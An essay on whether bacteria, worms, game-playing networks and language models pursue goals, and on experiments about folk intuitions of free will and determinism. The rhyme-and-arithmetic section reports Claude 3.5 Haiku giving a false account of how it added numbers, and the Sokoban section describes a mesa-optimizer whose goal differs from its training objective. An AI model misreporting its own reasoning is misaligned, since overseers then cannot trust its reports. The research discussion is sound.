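In 2025 Frank Martela used List's framework to argue that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List describes Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own, but makes no such claim about current systems and says he wants to provide a way of thinking about the question. He also objects to the term "functional free will" because it may sound like a lesser kind of free will. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that a machine or a person could lack.

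List's objection is reasonable if we accept his view of possibility. But Fischer holds that freedom means being able to add to the actual past in more than one way, and a reader who agrees will think List has left out the most interesting kind of possibility. That reader will find the word "functional" helpful, because it makes clear that Martela is not claiming the physics inside the computer leaves anything open.

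A language model's own account of its choices is weak evidence that it has this capacity, because the account may be plausible but false, like the self-driving car's story about misreading a sign. If a model writes that it chose the train because the train was faster than the bus, a researcher could test this by changing the model's internal representation of how long the train takes and seeing whether it then recommends the bus.

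## What was found in systems that have been opened and studied

Researchers have already done experiments like this on both living things and trained networks. Looking inside sometimes gave them less reason to think that a system was pursuing a goal, and sometimes more.

### A bacterium and a worm

Biologists understand how the gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food better than almost any other behaviour. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When the filaments all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and the cell swims fairly straight for about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer, but in 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope and found that their straight runs lasted longer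 when they happened to be heading towards more of an attractive chemical. On average, these longer runs are enough to bring the cells to it.

The cell has to compare the present with the recent past, and biologists know how it does this. Receptors on its surface bind the chemical. When there is little of it, they activate a protein called CheA, which attaches phosphate to another protein, CheY. CheY then makes the filaments more likely to turn clockwise. When more of the chemical arrives, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly add small chemical tags to the receptors, or remove them, until CheA's activity returns to its usual level. The tags record roughly how much of the chemical there was a few seconds ago. Biologists have tested this account by removing parts. A cell without CheY hardly ever tumbles, and a cell without the protein that takes the phosphate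 off CheY tumbles almost constantly.

This memory makes the bacterium a slightly better candidate for agency than a thermostat, because it responds to whether conditions are improving and not just to how they are now. But other findings count against it. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, so the cell tracks the chemical whether or not it can use it as food. A single cell would also fail the causal test for agents. If an experimenter put a slow poison wherever the sugar was, the cell would keep swimming towards the sugar, although its descendants might evolve to avoid it.

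The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the usual adult form has exactly 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of nearly all the connections between them, traced through thousands of electron microscope pictures. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used the wiring to explain how the worm responds to touch. By killing chosen neurons with a laser, they worked out which ones make it back away from a touch on the head and move forward after a touch on the tail.

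The map is still not enough to predict most of what a worm will do. It doesn't give the strength of each connection, and neurons also affect each other through chemicals that drift between cells with no direct connection. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded. They covered more than 23,000 pairs, and the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. The same smell can also affect the same worm differently at different times, partly because of what its neurons were doing when the smell arrived.

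The worm has a better claim to agency than the bacterium because it learns from what happens to it. Being hard to predict doesn't set the worm apart, since nobody can predict exactly when a bacterium will tumble either. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann found that worms that had fallen ill from eating a harmful bacterium later avoided its smell, and that this learning depended on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Knowing about the serotonin gives us no reason to deny that the worm learned what to avoid.

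### A network that plans where to push boxes

Engineers set up a neural network as layers of simple units, and a training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network does its task well, so nobody writes the rules it follows. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often train a "probe", a simple program that tries to predict something of interest from the numbers inside the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Even a probe that predicts a network's future outputs doesn't show that the network is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably do this for a model that just counts in twos. So researchers also change the numbers inside the network and watch what it does.

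Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a network that plays Sokoban. In this game a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned by trial and error, and nobody had given it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. Yet it behaved as if it planned, for instance by solving more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

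The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A probe given only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for that square did far better than a similar probe given the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

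Then they tried to change the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern that meant "the player will never step here" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and they added a pattern for the first step of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30 per cent for random patterns of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box was harder, and worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

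These experiments are good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker because it came mostly from examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing evidence by working out how a network of the same design builds a plan. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with a number for each square of the board. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. Connections between neighbouring squares extend a route one square at a time. If the route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

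To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what certain channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan cut the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of plan channels does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also used their understanding to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they increased the strength of its route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4.

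Before anyone studied this network's workings, it was reasonable to doubt that it planned. There is much less room for doubt now, because the explanation of how it works includes a representation of the board, a set of targets, and routes that the network drops when they fail. The plan is made of numbers spreading across a grid, but that doesn't count against its being a plan any more than being made of neurons counts against a person's.

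Understanding the network also gave evidence against one goal that an observer might have ascribed to it, saving steps. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, and its training included a small penalty for every step, but the numbers in its channels don't encode how long a route is. The shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer route. They conclude that it is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, and that its goal differs slightly from the one its trainers rewarded.

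The network has at most a narrow kind of agency. Its plans adapt to new walls and extra boxes, but what it has learned about how boxes move is fixed in its connections. If someone changed the rules so that the player could pull boxes, it would presumably keep planning as if only pushing were possible. The researchers couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, so even this small network isn't fully understood.

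### A winning move that the network finds and rejects

Leela Chess Zero is a much larger system. Like other strong chess programs, it normally uses a human-written search procedure that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched the search off and studied only the network that suggests moves. This network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. It plays very well, possibly by recognizing moves that look good without working out what they lead to.

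In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should compute something about h4 before it outputs the knight move. The researchers could test this because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the numbers for a single square from that run into a run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the right move became.

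In one of the middle layers, patching the square of White's second move would typically reduce a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 13 per cent. Patching even the most sensitive of the squares with no special role would reduce it only to about 37 per cent. A probe could also read off White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the researchers could do serious damage by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. That number controlled how much information passed from the square of White's second move to the square of the first.

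Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so their results are limited evidence of how Leela handles ordinary positions. They also did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This varies a great deal between positions.

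Even so, Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong, including many in which the right move led to a forced checkmate. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved giving up material, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Another output of the network estimates who is winning, and in 97 per cent of cases it rated the position after the right move above the one after Leela's move.

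Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they changed the network's activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. It then failed some puzzles it had solved before, but its success rate on a general set rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

These failures don't rule out that Leela is an agent, since a chess player who sees a brilliant sacrifice but loses her nerve is still one. But they show that a researcher who finds a plan inside a system can't assume the system will carry it out. Someone who only watched Leela play would probably have concluded that it couldn't find the sacrifices.

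### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether a language model, which produces its text piece by piece, can plan ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to fit, or it might have written most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation.

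Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find improvisation. They built an approximate copy of Claude from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as a word or a rhyme. They traced how features affected one another in the copy, then tested their findings on Claude itself. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well. In another test, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about grey clouds and rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world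 is wet and green."

There was no evidence of this sort for the robot with a destination on its screen and a groove to guide its wheels. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether Claude had improvised the rest or their method had missed the plans.

In the same study, Claude did arithmetic in a way that people might find less impressive. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the answer is around 92, separately works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and combines these to get 95. The second step relies on a memorized table, though one much smaller than the table in Block's conversation machine. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school. Examining its internal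 workings showed that this account was false. The table is also more useful than it looks, because Claude used the same entry to predict when an astronomical observation would end and in which year a journal had published a particular volume.

Findings from 2026 differ on how common planning is in other language models. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing correctly between "a" and "an" requires anticipating the word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" when it should. When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned word, "an" became less likely, and when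 they made those features five times as strong in models that had failed, "an" became much more likely. So these models plan one word ahead. In rhyming couplets they often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to reach it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more generous conclusion. They examined 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found what they call implicit planning in all of them. When they added a pattern that stood for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, most of the models rhymed with that instead. This alone doesn't rule out improvisation, because the change would also affect a model that considered rhyme only when choosing its last word. Their other test gives better evidence of planning. They took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first lines and the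 final words, and asked the models to finish them. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to it. Part of the effect could come from the poem's subject, since a line about the moon might end in "night" without any planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how easily a probe can mislead. In the largest models of three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but relied on the last word of the previous line as they wrote. They might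 still have been planning from that word. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, so the 63 per cent is a rough figure, but the contrast between the models is clear.

Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model uses a plan at the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B. All three models can write rhyming couplets, so reading the couplets wouldn't have revealed the difference. A rhyme is a very small goal that lasts for only one line, and none of these studies followed a model through a long task in which it had to keep pursuing a goal when things went wrong. But they do undermine the argument that a system that produces one word at a time can't be aiming at anything further ahead.

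### Whether looking inside is enough

The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers expect too much from findings like these. Researchers typically decide whether a model has beliefs or intentions by listing what such a state should do and then looking inside the model for something that does it. Friedman and Duede object that different mental states can fit the same list. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Belief and acceptance would both guide what she says in court, and a probe that looked for statements she treated as true might respond to either. To tell them apart, one would have to see what she does elsewhere, perhaps when a friend asks her whether to lend the client money.

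Friedman and Duede apply the objection to the rhyming experiments. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that planned words lack the commitment of a human intention, because the rejected options continue to influence the line. A model planning to end a line with "hat" may write one that would also work with "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people do this too. Someone who plans to drive to a wedding may choose a hotel near the station in case the car breaks down, and she still intends to drive. They don't claim that Claude has intentions. They think researchers can't settle the matter by studying one representation in isolation, just as a biologist couldn't discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They recommend varying the instructions, the tools and the earlier conversation, and preferring tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

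This criticism is fair for the rhyming studies, which show what certain representations do in short poems but little about what they do elsewhere. It applies less to the work on Sokoban, where researchers checked the plans against behaviour in hundreds of levels, some unlike any in training. The history of the bacterium also supports Friedman and Duede. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved bacteria into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them. The new solution was equally strong on every side, but for a while the cells swam on without tumbling, so they must have been comparing it with what they had sensed before. Experiments on behaviour had shown that the cells had a memory, which researchers could then look for inside them.

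But behaviour needs interpretation too. Two models can write equally good couplets by different methods, and Leela can miss a checkmate that one of its layers has found. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can contribute, and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation. Finding out whether a system has a goal seems to require alternating between studying its behaviour and its internals. Researchers notice that a system keeps reaching the same result, find something inside that might represent that result, change it, and see whether the system pursues the new result in circumstances they haven't tried.

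### How much anyone understands

For the largest models, this work has barely begun. In one sense, engineers know far more about a language model than biologists know about the worm. They have the strength of every connection, can record all of the model's activity, and can repeat an experiment exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the strange position of a science whose researchers know essentially everything about how a network carries out its arithmetic but very little about what the arithmetic achieves. A physicist who could track every particle in a storm but had no concept of wind or pressure would be in a similar position.

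Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was small by the standards of its time, and there is no obvious reason to think that researchers understand today's much larger models any better. If researchers look for a goal in such a model and don't find one, that is weak evidence that it has none.

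People who say that a language model can't be an agent because we know how it works are therefore usually talking about the arithmetic. They are right that a model only multiplies and adds numbers. But this is true of both Gemma-3-27B, which stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it, and Qwen3-32B, which stores one there but doesn't use it, so the arithmetic doesn't distinguish them.

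## When people give or withdraw the label

Someone who hears that a language model only multiplies and adds may still conclude that it isn't an agent. The AI effect suggests that many people react this way, but most of the evidence for it comes from remarks by people who built or studied such machines. Experiments can show more precisely what leads people to call something an agent, free, or responsible, and what changes their minds.

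Most of these experiments are about humans. For about twenty years, experimental philosophers, who test claims about what ordinary people think by asking them, have studied whether people think free will is compatible with determinism. They usually use short stories, which let them stipulate that a man is as fully determined as any computer program and see whether readers still hold him responsible.

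### A murderer in a determined universe

In an early story by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, a supercomputer in 2150 deduces from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world that Jeremy Hall, who won't be born for another twenty years, will rob a bank in 2195, and he does. When the researchers asked whether Jeremy was to blame, 83 per cent of people said yes. Two other stories had similar results. These findings challenged philosophers such as Robert Kane, who had written that in his experience most ordinary people start out as incompatibilists.

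Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that the answers depended on how the researchers had asked the question. They told students at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Given everything that came before, John had to decide to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same except for human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have chosen something else.

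The students first said which universe was more like ours, and over 90 per cent chose B. This fits an earlier experiment in which Nichols told children and adults about a girl who steals a candy bar and a pot of water that comes to the boil, and asked whether each event had to happen if everything had been the same up to that moment. They said yes more often about the water than about the girl. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people in a wide range of cultures reject determinism.

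Nichols and Knobe then randomly split the students into two groups. They asked one group whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. The other group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A. He wants to be with his secretary, so before leaving on a business trip he sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. In this group, 72 per cent said Bill is fully morally responsible, which can't be true if nobody in Universe A can be.

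Nichols and Knobe tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family, in case the details of the fire had made people forget which universe he lived in. They asked whether it was possible that he was fully responsible. Half the students said it was, which was still far more than had said so about people in general.

Nichols and Knobe thought emotion explained the difference. To test this, they compared two stories about particular men, one who stalks and rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. When the story was set in Universe A, most students said the tax cheat couldn't be fully responsible, while a clear majority said the rapist could. In Universe B, most said either man could be. The groups were small, with 44 students in the whole Universe A comparison, but the result fits other research on anger and blame. In one experiment, people who had just watched a film of a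 bully beating up a teenager judged careless strangers in unrelated stories more harshly than people who had watched abstract shapes.

People may have a theory that determinism rules out responsibility, but give a mistaken answer about Bill because anger stops them from applying it. Nichols and Knobe lean towards this explanation. But feelings such as anger and gratitude may instead be part of how we normally judge responsibility, in which case the answer about Bill is the better guide to what people think. People could then judge individual cases well and still answer abstract questions about responsibility badly, just as someone can speak a language well and still give bad answers about its grammar. Or people may judge individual cases by a fast, unconscious process that doesn't draw on their general theories.

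Emotion is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nahmias and colleagues found much the same pattern whether the person in the deterministic story robbed a bank, saved a child from a burning building or went jogging, and jogging is unlikely to provoke outrage. Unlike the abstract question, a story about a particular person, such as Bill, also tells readers what he wanted and how he set about getting it, so they can see him as an agent before they consider whether he is free.

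The students, like philosophers, disagreed about how to resolve the conflict. In a last, very small experiment, Nichols and Knobe explained the inconsistency to 19 people and asked which judgement they would keep. Ten kept the general principle, and nine kept the judgement that Bill was responsible.

### Thoughts or neurons

Bill's story changes how readers feel about a determined person. In 2007, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran instead varied the description of what caused people's decisions, which is closer to what an engineer learns by opening a machine. In some stories, people's thoughts, desires and plans completely caused their decisions, while in others, chemical reactions and neural processes in their brains did. The decisions were equally determined in both. According to the summary in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* (Cova and Martinez,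 2024), readers were more likely to regard free will and responsibility as compatible with determinism when they read the psychological version.

People sometimes withdraw the label from humans too, when the description changes from reasons to mechanisms, and prejudice against machines can't explain that. According to List's argument about levels, both descriptions could be true of the same person making the same decision. If so, it would be a mistake to hold that person responsible under only one of them.

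But the readers may have had a better reason than this suggests. If someone tells us that neural processes completely caused a decision, we may assume that the person's thoughts didn't. In ordinary conversation, "the ice caused the crash" implies that the driver wasn't drunk. Readers who understood the story that way were right to say that the people in it weren't free, because their wishes had nothing to do with what they did. The experiment would then show how people understand a sentence about neurons, but little about whether they think free will needs anything more than neurons.

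In a related experiment, researchers told people about a brain-imaging technology that could perfectly predict everything a person would decide. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that about four in five said such a technology wouldn't rule out free will. This counts against the idea that people stop seeing someone as an agent once an observer can predict her. But when David Rose and colleagues studied similar stories, they found that many readers hadn't accepted what the stories stipulated. For example, they said that a person with exactly the same brain activity could still have acted differently, which is inconsistent with perfect prediction from the brain.

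### Reading determinism as helplessness

Dylan Murray and Nahmias thought that a misunderstanding of the word "caused" explained much of the disagreement. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2012), they asked people who had read stories set in a deterministic universe whether what someone there wants or believes affects what they do. Many said no. Murray and Nahmias call this "bypassing", because the causes of an action would have to go around the person's mind.

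Determinism doesn't imply bypassing. If John decided to have French fries because he was hungry and likes them, his wishes made a difference, as Maria's did when she ordered soup. If he had been bypassed, his wishes would have made no difference, like those of d'Holbach's swimmer. Murray and Nahmias found that most people who seemed to be incompatibilists had read the story as describing bypassing, and that most of the people who hadn't read it that way believed a determined person could be free. They concluded that the apparent incompatibilists were only expressing the obvious thought that nobody is free if their own mind has no influence on what they do.

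Rose and Nichols argued in 2013 that people think the mind is bypassed in a determined universe because they have already decided that nobody there can make a choice. On this account, the belief that the mind is bypassed doesn't explain why people deny free will. In their experiments, people had trouble accepting that determined agents choose, but not that they add numbers. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found something similar for behaviour that people think of as active, such as resisting an urge. If these researchers are right, many people imagine a determined human being as rather like a calculator, able to work things out but not to decide anything. They would then be rejecting compatibilism much more thoroughly than if they were only confused about causes.

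Gunnar Björnsson and Pereboom gave another reason for doubt. Someone who answers that a person's wishes have "no effect" may mean only that earlier events produced the wishes, so the wishes weren't the ultimate source of the action. In one of their studies, most of the apparent bypassers agreed with a description in which earlier events cause the action through the person's mind, so they understood determinism and still objected to it.

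People also make the opposite mistake of reading indeterminism into a story that rules it out, which researchers call "intrusion". Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave people the supercomputer story and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that Jeremy Hall would not do what the computer had predicted. In a determined universe the answer is 0, but more than half gave a higher number. Someone's judgment that Hall is responsible is not evidence for compatibilism if they believe there was a chance he would not rob the bank.

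Nadelhoffer's group then measured intrusion and bypassing together with a third error, fatalism, which is the belief that an outcome would have happened even if earlier events had been different. In their first study, 57 per cent of people made the intrusion error, 91 per cent the bypassing error and 90 per cent the fatalism error. In the second, the figures were 71, 43 and 67 per cent. A later comparison of seven well-known stories found that fewer than 3 per cent of people avoided all three errors. On these figures, hardly any participants in twenty years of research were answering the question the researchers meant to ask.

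Cova and Martinez doubt that people are this confused. They point out that intrusion and fatalism contradict each other, since one implies that John might have skipped the fries and the other that he would have had them no matter what. If 57 per cent of people made one error and 90 per cent the other, at least 47 per cent must have made both. More likely, many of them understood the story but misunderstood the questions. "He could have done otherwise" is true in a determined universe if it means that he would have done otherwise had he wanted to. When other researchers added that everything in the past stays the same, the rate of intrusion errors fell.

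Another experiment used a story in which someone keeps reliving the same day in a determined universe. Most readers seemed to understand that the same events, including human actions, would happen each time. Yet many of them were still classified as having misunderstood, based on their answers to the usual questions. Cova and Martinez also suspect that some participants in the earlier studies, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, weren't paying attention. They conclude from their own five studies that intrusion is much less common than it had seemed, and that a better description of determinism reduces the other errors.

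### After the misunderstandings

If each side can blame the other's results on careless reading, the obvious remedy is to ask people who read the story correctly. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, tried this with 158 people, mostly from Britain and the United States, excluding anyone with a philosophy degree. His stories stated that beliefs, desires and intentions cause or influence human decisions. The stories avoided crime and instead had characters choose French fries or decide to marry. Which of these decisions participants read about made no difference.

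Everyone read about a determined universe and about one that wasn't determined. For some people, the second was a universe in which earlier events don't completely cause what happens. For others, it was one in which everything is a matter of probabilities. If time went back to just before lunch, Peter would sometimes have the fries and sometimes a salad. Both stories describe an undetermined world. Carstensen asked whether free will was possible in each universe, and then checked how people had understood the story. These are the shares who said that it was:

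| Universe in the story | All answers | Answers without a detected misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events completely cause everything | 32% | 42% |
| Earlier events don't completely cause everything | 89% | 89% |
| Everything is a matter of probabilities | 62% | 91% |

In the first column, replacing "not completely caused" with "a matter of probabilities" lowered the figure for the undetermined universe by 27 percentage points. But nearly a third of the people who read the probabilistic story took it to mean that Peter could have had the salad only if he had wanted something different. The difference disappeared once Carstensen removed these misreadings, so it doesn't show that people dislike randomness in their decisions as much as necessity.

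Even when told explicitly that beliefs and desires cause decisions, about half the readers of the determined story said that beliefs and desires have no effect, which may be a misreading. Removing those answers and the other errors raised the share who allowed free will in a determined universe from 32 to 42 per cent. Murray and Nahmias would predict an increase, but 42 per cent is far below the large majority they found. Carstensen concludes that the ordinary idea of free will is incompatibilist.

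In his data, people who understood the stories were clearly less willing to ascribe free will in the determined universe than in the others, so determinism does bother them. It is less certain that most of them think it rules out free will. Only 50 answers about the determined universe passed the checks, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the true share who ascribe free will there could be slightly over half. Only 31 people understood both of the stories they read. Of these, 20 gave incompatibilist answers, 7 gave compatibilist ones, 2 thought free will impossible in either universe, and 2 thought it possible only in the determined one. Most people failed this test, and those who passed may also think differently from them about other things.

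In a second experiment, Carstensen and three colleagues compared people who believe that the mind is a separate substance from the body with people who believe that everything is physical. The physicalists seemed more inclined to think that determinism rules out free will, but they were also more likely to misread determinism as meaning that thoughts have no effects. Among participants who didn't misread it this way, the two groups agreed, a result that gave the 2025 article its title, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. The physicalists' misreading is a little surprising, because one might expect people who believe that thoughts are brain activity to find it easiest to see how a brain mechanism and a thought could both explain an action.

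General beliefs about free will may have little influence on how people treat each other. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) changed people's belief in free will and found no effect on their moral judgements. They found a strong effect when they changed how much capacity for choice a particular person seemed to have. Similarly, students in Nichols and Knobe's experiment who denied responsibility in principle might well have blamed Bill. Monroe, Brady and Malle's findings also suggest that someone deciding whether to blame a self-driving car would care less about whether its program is deterministic than about whether it seemed able to brake.

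### Gadgets, robots and chatbots

Readers who resist the idea that a person is determined seem to accept it more easily about a robot. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found far fewer intrusion errors for the robot than for the person, and took this as a sign that people have a special, undetermined conception of human agency. Cova and Martinez reply that people may instead have a special conception of robots, as the clearest example of something that can't do otherwise. To separate these possibilities, they compared a woman choosing a dessert with a cat choosing a basket to sleep in and with lightning striking one of three trees. On either explanation, people interpret the same stipulation differently for a person and a robot. An argument that treats the two alike, such as the parity argument, therefore has to overcome an assumption many people already hold.

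In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz, Nicholas Epley and colleagues tested something close to Turing's remark about prediction. People whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own. In another experiment, people ascribed more of a mind to gadgets, such as an alarm clock on wheels, when the researchers described them as unpredictable rather than predictable. People also ascribed more of a mind to something when they had an incentive to predict what it would do. In the last experiment, people who thought of an object in human terms found it easier to understand and predict.

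Waytz and colleagues infer that people ascribe minds partly to make sense of things that puzzle them. This supports the guess on LessWrong that bugs make a program feel like an agent, at least as a claim about psychology. It is also a reason to distrust the feeling, because a computer that crashes at random isn't pursuing anything. It is a worse candidate for agency than one that reliably finishes a backup even when the network fails. If people are more inclined to ascribe a mind to a machine when it malfunctions, they are responding to something other than evidence of a goal.

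Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested the effect of explanation more directly in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017). They had people watch, on video or in person, a small robot that moves around looking for human beings. Some also saw a live display of how the robot's control program was choosing what to do. Those who saw the display understood the robot's behaviour much better than the others did, but rated it no less intelligent. If explanation removes the impression of a mind, their ratings should have been lower. In one version of the experiment, better understanding went with a stronger impression that the robot was thinking.

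That is a good counterexample to the claim that people always withdraw the label once they can see how a machine works. But the display described the program by what the robot was trying to do, which is closer to the "thoughts, desires and plans" in Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran's stories than to the neurons. A display of the robot's motor voltages might have had the opposite effect. The robot was also simple, and few people would have been in awe of it before seeing the display.

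People disagree more about chatbots. List mentions 2024 research by the ethicist Aníbal Astobiza on whether people believe that AI systems have free will, and describes the answer as broadly negative. But people can deny that something has free will and still treat it as an agent in a weaker sense, as many would a dog. In another 2024 study, Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff had people interact with chatbots and then fill in a questionnaire. Timaite and Castelle report in *Agents without Agency* that the chatbots seemed agent-like to some participants and not to others. The participants may have differed because of what they already knew about the technology, what they meant by "agent", or how their conversations went.

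To find out whether explaining a language model changes whether people call it an agent, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after an explanation, and vary the explanation between groups. One group might learn that the model multiplies and adds several billion numbers. Another might learn that the model chose the word "rabbit" to end a line before writing that line, and that the line changed when researchers suppressed the choice. A third might learn that a different program only copies stored replies. A fourth would read an equally long text about the history of computing, in case people change their answers just because they are asked twice.

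If every explanation of the model or the program lowered people's ratings, the AI effect would be a reaction to being told how something works. If only the stored replies lowered them, people would be responding to the content of the explanation, as they should. If the arithmetic lowered them and the rhyme raised them, people would have judged the same model to be less or more of an agent depending on which description they read. Adding a fifth group that reads about neurons firing in a poet would improve the experiment further.

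### Whether an attribution can be wrong

Timaite and Castelle would say that experiments like these are the right way to study agency, because they think a thing becomes an agent when people treat it as one and hold it to account. Whether people do so varies with the observer and the setting. Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency is a property inside an individual, which could have more or less of it. They support their view with research on language. Samoan grammar, for example, can mark someone who acts on something differently from someone who merely falls, and anthropologists have used such marks to study whom speakers regard as an agent.

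Timaite and Castelle also worry that a company that persuades the public its program is an agent may find it easier to blame the program for the harm it does. This is a reasonable concern, and it gives people a reason to look closely at who is applying the label. But it seems to depend on the distinction between being an agent and being treated as one, which Timaite and Castelle want to drop. If being treated as an agent were enough to be one, a company that convinced everybody would have made its program an agent, and nobody could complain of being misled.

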